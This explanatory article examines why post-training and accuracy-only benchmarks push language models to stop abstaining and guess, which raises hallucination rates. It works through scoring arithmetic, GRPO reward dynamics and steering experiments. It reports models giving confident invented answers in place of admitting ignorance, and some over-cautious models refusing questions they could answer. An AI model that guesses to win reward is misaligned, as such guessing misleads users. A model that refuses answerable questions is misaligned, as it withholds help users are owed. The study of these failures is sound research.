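# Why post-training can erode a model's willingness to abstain faster than it improves accuracy

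## What abstention is and how it trades against right and wrong answers

A large language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. When asked a factual or mathematical question, the finished model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain. Abstaining means declining to give a specific answer because the model cannot determine one or because the question has none. Any specific answer, right or wrong, is an attempt.

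Developers use post-training partly to increase the number of correct answers, and it usually does. But in several experiments and some released models, researchers have found that it reduces abstentions by more than it increases correct answers, so wrong answers increase too. These wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations, are often fluent and confident.

### Where abstention begins and ends

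Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the literature, counts any refusal to answer, whether because of the question, the model's knowledge or a conflict with human values. This includes a chatbot turning down a request for help with a weapon. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that combines 20 datasets, excludes refusals made for policy or safety reasons. The narrower definition suits a study of accuracy because a safety refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

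Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the internal activity behind each and finds a shared core, with features specific to each kind emerging sharply in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partly shared internal directions and extends the comparison to ambiguous questions. Training aimed at one kind of refusal could plausibly shift the other, which is a reason to count them separately.

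A hedged answer is still an attempt. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and graded a wrong name as incorrect even when the model added that it was not totally sure. The grading instructions in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) treat "Most likely red" the same way. Graders disagree more about other cases. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test, counts vague replies and false claims that no record exists as incorrect, while Kirichenko and colleagues count a response that communicates uncertainty or caveats as an abstention. The same responses can therefore yield different abstention rates under different graders. Hedges are also a poor substitute for abstention as a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, so a reader who discarded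 every hedged answer would still see most of the errors.

Stated confidence is a number that a model attaches to an answer on request. "Paris, 30% confident" still counts as an attempt, not an abstention. When a model abstains, the number has no clear meaning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a test in which fourteen models were instructed to report 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer. The share of abstentions followed by exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across models. Some models reported values such as 0.95, plausibly their confidence in the decision to abstain.

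### Unknown answers and unanswerable questions

A model can have two different reasons to abstain. Sometimes the question has a definite answer that the model lacks, such as the birthday of a little-known person. Other times the question doesn't give enough information for anyone to answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't state the dog's weight.

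AbstentionBench deals mostly with unanswerable questions. It sorts them into six groups: no agreed answer exists, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the question is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Its label "answer unknown" means unknown to everyone, not just to the model. SimpleQA, by contrast, includes only questions with a single indisputable answer.

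How well a model recognises unanswerable questions is a poor guide to how well it recognises its own ignorance. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, asked 18 models to say which kind of difficulty had stopped them from answering. They scored each kind from 0 to 100 with F1, which rewards both catching real cases and avoiding false alarms. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at recognising unanswerable questions and 29.0 at recognising its own ignorance. The small open model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 69.8 and 4.0. On mathematics, some models showed the reverse pattern, including GPT-5 mini, which scored 60.2 and 89.5.

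Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a reason for the gap in five small and mid-sized models. The probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in most of the models, with scores of 0.64 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67). Readings of the models' internal activity did this far better, at 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the questions' wording reached 0.87, so much of that success came from surface cues. On real user questions with false premises, the best internal readings fell to 0.74 to 0.78, and answer probability stayed near chance.

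Researchers often cite studies of unanswerable questions as evidence about questions whose answers a model doesn't know, and vice versa. These results make that inference risky. For example, training a model to notice a missing premise may not change how it guesses at obscure birthdays.

### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to produce similar ones. How the model then handles questions it cannot answer depends partly on whether the examples include such questions.

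Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings. The main model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without the second model.

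Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets the reward with an automatic check instead of human preferences. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its answer with a known solution. The method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically.

Post-training pipelines vary a good deal in practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, has eight stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, developers who want reasoning models or agents often skip preference training and go straight to verifiable rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers alternating between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so their choice of test has some influence on the finished model. "Before and after post-training" can therefore refer to quite different interventions, and a comparison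 is only informative if it specifies the stage.

### The arithmetic of lost abstentions

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. As shares of all questions, the three sum to 100%:

C + W + A = 100

Accuracy (C), the error rate (W) and the abstention rate (A) always add up to 100%. If training raises accuracy by g points and lowers abstention by d points, the error rate changes by d − g points. Errors therefore increase whenever abstention falls by more points than accuracy rises.

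A hypothetical model is asked 100 questions. It gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. After training, it gets 48 right and 42 wrong, and abstains on 10. Accuracy has risen by 8 points and errors by 22, while abstention has fallen by 30. If the results on the 60 questions it had already answered stayed the same, 8 of its 30 new attempts were correct. That share, about 27%, is the marginal accuracy. But if training also corrected five old errors, only 3 of the 30 new attempts were correct, and the totals would be the same. Measuring marginal accuracy properly therefore requires comparing the two versions of the model question by question.

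The net score is correct answers minus wrong answers, with abstentions worth zero. It changes by g − (d − g), or 2g − d. In the example, that is 16 − 30 = −14, so the score drops from 20 to 6 even though accuracy improves. If the other answers stay the same, the net score rises only when more than half of the new attempts are correct. If 25 of the 30 had been correct, the model would have finished with 65 correct, 25 wrong and 10 abstentions, for a net score of 40.

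Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave GPT-5 mini the SimpleQA questions twice, the second time with an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and responses without an answer fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. If the model's other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the additional attempts were correct. The net score, correct minus wrong, fell from −4.8 to −54.9. The model was not retrained between the runs, so its willingness to answer rose by about 60 points without any change in its knowledge. Accuracy grading rewards guessing because the second run looks better on accuracy alone.

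Unanswerable questions need to be counted separately from answerable ones, because abstention is the right response to them and every attempt is an error. Marginal accuracy on them is therefore zero by construction, and each lost abstention adds one wrong answer. If a test mixes the two kinds of question, a larger share of unanswerable ones will by itself make the measured trade worse.

### Three meanings of "faster"

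The claim that abstention erodes faster than accuracy improves can refer to percentage points, as in the first example, where abstention fell by 30 points and accuracy rose by 8. Only this reading guarantees that the error rate rose.

"Faster" can also refer to proportional change. The same model lost 75% of its abstentions, while its accuracy rose by 20% relative to where it started. But proportions can mislead when abstention starts low. If a model goes from 80 correct answers, 15 wrong answers and 5 abstentions to 88, 11 and 1, it loses 80% of its abstentions and its accuracy rises by only 10% in relative terms, yet it makes 4 fewer errors.

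"Faster" can also refer to time within a training run. Suppose the invented model reaches 48 correct answers, 42 wrong answers and 10 abstentions after 200 training steps, and 72, 18 and 10 after 2,000. Abstention collapsed early and accuracy improved later, so the final model makes slightly fewer errors than the original 20. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would report serious damage, while one who tested only the final model would miss both that damage and the fact that the model still rarely abstains on questions beyond its knowledge.

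### Hallucination rate and calibration

Some benchmarks report a hallucination rate, which differs from the error rate in its denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct. The result is the share of these responses in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The table applies both measures to the invented figures.

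| Invented case | Correct | Wrong (error rate, %) | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20/60 = 33% |
| New attempts mostly wrong | 48 | 42 | 10 | 6 | 42/52 = 81% |
| New attempts mostly right | 65 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25/35 = 71% |
| Accuracy catches up later | 72 | 18 | 10 | 54 | 18/28 = 64% |

Between the first row and the last, the error rate falls from 20% to 18% while the hallucination rate nearly doubles. This is slightly better for a user who counts false statements, but much worse for one who relies on the model to admit when it doesn't know the answer. The error rate equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of responses that were not correct. For example, Jackson and colleagues report 39% accuracy and a 64% hallucination rate for Grok 4, which implies wrong answers on about 39% of all questions (64%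 of the 61% that were not correct).

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways, by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage and by asking the same question 100 times to see how often the most frequent answer came back.

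Good calibration does not imply a willingness to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, while abstention depends on what the model does when its confidence is low. Researchers commonly compute calibration on attempts only, as *KoSimpleQA* does, so when training removes abstentions, the calculation includes harder questions that the model used to decline. The calibration figure can then worsen even if the model's confidence on its earlier attempts has not changed.

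### When fewer abstentions are an improvement

A model can also abstain too much. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which supervised fine-tuning made models more conservative and led to more incorrect refusals. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a related effect in models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. Models sometimes abstained on problems that lightly penalised models often answered correctly. The reasoning before these abstentions looked much like the reasoning before abstentions that avoided an error.

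An over-cautious model should abstain less. When the hypothetical model goes from 40 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 40 abstentions to 65, 25 and 10, it makes five more errors, but most users would still prefer the new version. A higher error rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model got worse, because that depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If each wrong answer loses L points instead of one, new attempts raise the score only when more than L/(1 + L) of them are correct. The model gets 25 of its 30 new attempts right, or 83%, which is above the 75% needed at a penalty of three but below the 90% needed at a penalty of nine.

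Detecting over-caution requires questions that the model should answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right option and once with a wrong option in its place, to measure needless abstentions separately from unjustified answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also included answerable questions and found that models were generally right when they abstained. That evidence suggests that over-caution was the less common fault, and that most of the abstentions further training could have removed were worth keeping.

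## Why grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing

A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will usually score higher on accuracy than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech built an explanation of hallucination around this fact in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI published in September 2025. In their explanation, pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to invent facts it never learned, and the tests used afterwards give developers little reason to remove that tendency. A revised version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, with a new experiment, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

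### Facts missing from the training data

Pretraining teaches a model to predict how text like its training data continues. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so large models rarely get them wrong. But a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot infer it from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model lacks by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The model may remember those facts, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the data altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday examples in the training data concern birthdays mentioned only once, then roughly 20% of new examples drawn in the same way will concern birthdays the model has never seen.

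A pretrained model tends to answer these questions anyway, because it imitates text in which a date usually follows the words "was born on". With 365 dates to choose from, it is nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least the share of one-off facts, minus some corrections. With 100 million training examples, the corrections for the number of possible dates and for sampling error come to about two percentage points, so the model would get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Even a perfect memory would not get the model below this bound. In their supplement, they construct a model that remembers every fact it has seen and picks at random among the possible answers to the rest, and its error rate comes close to the bound.

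The last correction is for miscalibration. Calibration here means that responses the model gives high probability are about as common in the training text as in its own output. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated, so the bound would not apply to it. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, republished from The Conversation, calls hallucinations mathematically inevitable. OpenAI rejects that conclusion because models can abstain when uncertain. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

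### Why any chance of being right beats abstaining

Accuracy grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining and answering wrongly both score 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is worth a quarter of a point.

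Kalai and colleagues prove that under accuracy-only grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. If a question has a correct answer among finitely many candidates, at least one candidate must have some chance of being correct, while abstaining scores zero. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it also applies to a model that can search the web. When the search finds nothing, guessing still gives the model a better expected score than abstaining.

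If no specific answer to an unanswerable question can earn the point, a guess and an abstention both score zero, so accuracy grading favors neither. A test can fix this by marking abstention as the correct answer. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, does this for a question that describes two people fleeing a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb.

### The penalty that makes abstaining pay

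Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points, while an abstention still scores zero. The expected score from answering becomes p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when

p > L/(1 + L)

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are worth the same. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

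The tester can get the same result by rewarding abstention instead, with 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p points on average and abstaining earns t.

A hypothetical example shows how much the penalty matters. Two models can each correctly answer the same 50 of 100 questions. The careful model abstains on the other 50. The guessing model answers them all and gets 10 right, for a total of 60 correct and 40 wrong answers.

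| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 50 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 50 | −60 |
| 9 | 90% | 50 | −300 |

The guessing model scores 10 points higher on accuracy and 30 points lower on net score. The ranking flips at a penalty of a quarter of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%, because one in five of the model's guesses is right. The American SAT used the same penalty until 2016, according to *Paper close reading*, a 2026 blog commentary on the abstract and introduction of the OpenAI paper. SAT questions had five options, so random guessing gained nothing on average.

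Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues credit it partly to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Entrance exams such as India's JEE and GATE have deducted marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues criticize the best-known tests of language models for not doing so.

### How popular benchmarks grade

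"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines four prominent leaderboards as of mid-2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each use a single test. SWE-bench tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. Of the ten benchmarks these leaderboards cover, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for instance, a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero.

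The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, which rewards guessing even more.

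The survey covers only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence. It is good evidence about the headline scores that developers were publishing in 2025. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included three of the ten: GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The survey is weaker evidence about testing as a whole. HELM's full collection contains hundreds of evaluations, including BBQ, and some of them credit abstention. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Some developers have also adopted other scores since the survey. Kalai and colleagues, for example, take the term "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

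### Stating the rule in the question

The paper argues that adding a separate hallucination test would achieve little, because a model that abstained properly would do well on it but lose points on all the established tests. It proposes changing the established tests instead, and having each question state how it will be scored, which it calls an open rubric. One version tells the model that correct answers receive 1 point and incorrect answers −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Another says that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

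Stating the scoring rule in the prompt removes a conflict between accuracy and caution, because a model can then guess on one question and abstain on the next, depending on the penalty for a wrong answer. Without the rule, it has to use one level of caution for every test, and no level is best under all penalties. For example, GPT-5 mini was less accurate than the older o4-mini under SimpleQA's ordinary prompt but more accurate when the prompt told both models to guess.

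The *Nature* version tests whether open rubrics would make a method for reducing hallucinations more attractive to developers. With this method, the model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives scores per 100 questions, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
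|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With the ordinary prompt, the method lowered accuracy for all four models but raised their net scores, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the method raised both accuracy and net scores. But the accuracy gain there came from having each model pick the better of its two answers, a different procedure that the researchers used because the prompt prohibited abstaining. Stating the penalty also helped without the method, raising Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22.

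The models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the original wording of the threshold instruction. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it.

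Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent rule-follower could make, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. Without the extra line, a model made such inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions. To test whether this was because the models did not know how likely they were to be right, Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

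The two sets of results are compatible, since the *Nature* experiment used much stronger models. But Moon's results show that models can abstain more under an open rubric in reaction to the wording. People designing open-rubric benchmarks therefore need to ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the answers change in the right direction.

### Disagreement about the right penalty

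Some critics object that people don't want a chatbot that abstains. The Live Science article predicts that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. It calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the OpenAI paper, but that paper's theorem concerns pretrained models and arbitrary facts, and the paper did not measure what users ask. The article's evidence about users is an anecdote from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertainty.

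Even so, an unhelpful reply does have a cost, and a score of zero for abstaining ignores it. Suppose that each abstention costs the user a points. Answering is then worthwhile when p − (1 − p)L > −a, or

p > (L − a)/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention loses 1, the confidence threshold for answering drops from 75% to 50%. It reaches zero only when an abstention is as bad as a wrong answer. Users' impatience is a reason for a lower threshold, but it justifies guessing at everything only if users would be as happy with a false answer as with none.

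The proposal allows for this because it does not fix how often a model should abstain. At a threshold of zero, the model gives its best guess, and Vempala said in the talk that the target could change with the context. The Live Science article also objects to the amount of computation needed to estimate confidence for millions of queries. The method in the *Nature* experiment, for example, needs two answers and a comparison for each question. The article accepts that the extra computation would be justified in areas such as medical diagnosis and financial trading.

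The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for an elevator, and overstating the elevator's limit is worse than understating it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't set numbers. Penalties of 0.01 and 99 both fit that ranking, but the first makes answering worthwhile above about 1% confidence and the second only above 99%.

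The 2025 paper describes a penalty based on real-world harm as impractical, since it would vary with the problem, the application and the users, but argues that a test can be fair even without the ideal penalty. If the question states the threshold, the grading is objective even when the threshold is arbitrary or random, and a good model can do well at every threshold.

This solves the problem for testers better than for users. The *Nature* version acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. The model has to judge from the request how bad an error would be, and an open rubric does not test that skill. The paper suggests that tests with hidden, context-specific penalties could test it, though assessing the different harms would be difficult. It also acknowledges that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained ignores the size of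 an error and has no category for a useful hedge.

Ravikumar proposes publishing the abstention rate and calibration measures beside accuracy, along with a score that separates correct, wrong and abstained responses. Readers could then apply whatever penalty suits their use.

### From an incentive to a trained model

The mathematics describes how a test-taker that knows the grading rule should answer to get the highest expected score. It does not show that any developer trained a model to do this. Taking a test does not change a model, and OpenAI's summary says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations have an indirect influence because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by their effect on benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores would have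 counted against one useful method, but not whether any developer has rejected such a method for that reason.

Ravikumar distinguishes two ways a benchmark can affect a model. Developers may use its scores to choose which model to release, or train on its questions with its grading rule as the reward. The second is much more direct, because the training itself then favours attempts over abstentions.

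*Paper close reading* points out that leading models have come to hallucinate less while their benchmark scores have kept rising, which is awkward for the indirect route. When the commentary's author asked newer models for Kalai's birthday, the 2025 paper's opening question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 abstained, while DeepSeek's default chat model made up a date three times in a row. Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. OpenAI also released GPT-5 mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. Ravikumar calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient, and credits training for honesty with part of the improvement. If that training has already helped this much under the old benchmarks, the case that reform is necessary looks weaker.

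The same commentary offers a rival explanation, which is that graders make mistakes. Human raters and reward models often cannot check an obscure fact, so they may reward a plausible falsehood more than an honest "I don't know". Penalising wrong answers would not help in that case, because the grader would mark them as correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can help distinguish between the two explanations, because its automatic checks make far fewer such mistakes but usually still score an abstention as zero. If abstention also falls under this training, grader mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause.

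## Why training can remove abstention before it adds knowledge

Accuracy grading favors guessing over abstaining, but that doesn't explain why abstention should disappear early in training, before the model has become much more accurate. How quickly abstention disappears depends on how reinforcement learning changes the model. The simplest case is a binary reward, which uses the accuracy grade, 1 or 0, as the training signal.

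### One question, eight rollouts

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each training question several times, and each sampled response is called a rollout. GRPO converts the rollouts' rewards into advantages, using a formula that appears in Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

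Training then makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 3 abstentions | 0 | −0.38 | −1.13 |
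| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.38 | −1.51 |

An honest "I don't know" and an invented date get exactly the same push downward. (If wrong answers alone lost points, the abstentions here would score above the group's average.)

Now suppose the model doesn't know the answer, and its eight rollouts are three abstentions and five wrong answers. Every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The advantages are also 0 when all eight rollouts are correct. Under a binary reward, the model learns only from questions where some rollouts are correct and others aren't, and these become scarcer during training. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers can easily mistake the resulting plateau in reward for a finished run.

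Training therefore makes abstention less likely whenever a group contains both an abstention and a correct answer. Groups without a correct answer don't make it more likely, even though abstaining was the right choice there.

### A model with two parameters

The group example gives the direction of each push but not the relative speed of the changes. For that, consider an invented model with two parameters, which is an illustration and not a description of a real network. It abstains with probability q, and its attempts are correct with probability p. Its expected reward is

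(1 − q)p

Training adjusts each probability through its logit, the logarithm of its odds. The slope of the expected reward in each logit shows how hard training pushes on it:

- abstention logit: −p·q(1 − q)
- correctness logit: (1 − q)p(1 − p)

The abstention logit's slope is never positive, so training never raises abstention, but the formulas alone do not imply that abstention collapses first. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the abstention and correctness slopes have magnitudes of 0.075 and 0.105, so the correctness logit moves faster. The abstention logit moves faster only when q is greater than 1 − p. A small first step that lowers abstention by 1.9 percentage points raises accuracy by about 1.7 points, so errors hardly change.

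### The shared-disposition hypothesis

Abstaining may be a single disposition that the model applies to all questions, while a correct answer depends on facts or skills particular to each question. If so, abstention would collapse before the model gains knowledge, because every question with mixed results would lower the same abstention logit, but only a question about a particular person's birthday would teach the model that birthday.

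Now suppose the invented model has 100 questions, with one shared abstention logit and a separate correctness logit for each question. At the start, the slope for the abstention logit is still 0.075, but the slope for each correctness logit is a hundredth of what it was, because each question contributes a hundredth of the average reward. The abstention logit therefore moves about 71 times as fast as each correctness logit. The table follows training until abstention has fallen to 5%.

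| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| After, one question with its own abstention logit | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After, 100 questions sharing an abstention logit | 31% | 64% | 5% |

In the shared case, the fraction of correct attempts rose only from 30% to 33%. Nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from attempting more questions, and errors have almost doubled.

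### Why wrong answers survive

Wrong answers and abstentions both earn no reward, but training can remove abstentions faster because wrong answers, like correct ones, are attempts. In the group of eight, the five attempts have a combined advantage of +1.13 and the three abstentions have −1.13. Training on this group therefore strengthens the habit of answering, even though four of the five answers were wrong.

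GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all of its words, including the first few. If right and wrong answers begin alike and abstentions begin differently, the opening of an answer becomes more likely. The specific wrong answers become less likely, but they often differ, so making "3 March" less likely frees probability for both the right date and another wrong one, such as "9 June".

On questions where no rollout is correct, training doesn't make the wrong answers less likely. If the habit of answering carries over from other questions, the model starts giving wrong answers to these questions where it used to abstain, even when the grader never rewards a false answer.

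### Evidence that abstention is shared

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer the closest published theory in *Abstention as an Action*. Their reward also deducts points for wrong answers, so they study a drift towards constant abstention, but that drift depends on the same assumption, that all questions share a component. They prove that a model with a separate answer-or-abstain logit for each question instead ends up answering approximately the questions it should.

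In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On separate questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, though the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when made to answer. The median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the harder questions, so learning from those questions had made the model abstain on the easier ones.

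In the same control on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward signal came only from the easier questions. The model's rate of answering such questions rose from 0.51 to 0.93 in ten steps, far too few to teach it many facts. This single run shows that abstention can fall quickly, but not that the fall is harmful, since most of the new answers were probably correct. The experiments also forced the model to choose between two set first words, one for answering and one for refusing, and abstention may be less uniform when a model can phrase it freely.

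Developers often add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this doesn't reliably protect abstention. Setting the deduction for wrong answers to zero in Che and colleagues' equations gives the binary case. If each question has its own abstention logit, that logit settles p/β below its starting point, where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.05, the top of the range they treat as typical, abstention falls from 50% to about 0.25% on a question with p = 0.3, but only to 45% on one with p = 0.01, so the model still often abstains where it knows almost nothing. If these two questions share a logit, however, abstention falls to about 4% on both.

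Training results also fit the idea that a model's willingness to abstain is shared across topics. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward on general-knowledge questions only. Its abstention rate on biomedical questions still fell from 21.8% to 0.0%.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for the disposition to abstain inside Qwen3-1.7B and found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers. Pushing the activity against this direction just before the first word turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers, but left 93% of 30 correct answers correct. Kazei found no comparable direction that made answers correct.

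The three small models in the study also abstained differently despite similar accuracy, which ranged from 30% to 32%. On questions about events after their training data ended, when the models didn't answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B only about a third of the time. However, all of Qwen's refusals were on such questions, so its direction may track dates more than a lack of knowledge. Gemma 2 2B's refusals were also harder to remove. Weaker pushes still turned about half of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers, but at least 26 of Gemma's 30 remained.

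### How far the sharing extends

Whether different kinds of refusal share a direction depends on how researchers measure it. Similarity between directions runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 between knowledge-based and safety-based refusals at the layer where they align best. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports only 0.09 to 0.19 among refusals due to ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety, at the layers where intervening works best.

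Even weakly aligned directions can affect one another. In the second study, weakening the safety direction led Qwen3-4B to name an invented actress when asked who played a fictional character, a question on which it had previously expressed uncertainty. But changing the direction for ambiguous questions did not affect safety refusals. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture of shared and separate effects across 11 sets of prompts. Strengthening any of the directions raised refusals in nearly the same way. But after the safety direction was removed, refusal rates were still roughly 30% to 50% on incomplete, unsupported and similar requests.

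These experiments show that a shared mechanism for abstention exists, but not that reinforcement learning acts on it. The decision to abstain also depends on the particular question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal directions that track whether a model recognises a person or thing. Changing these directions made the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

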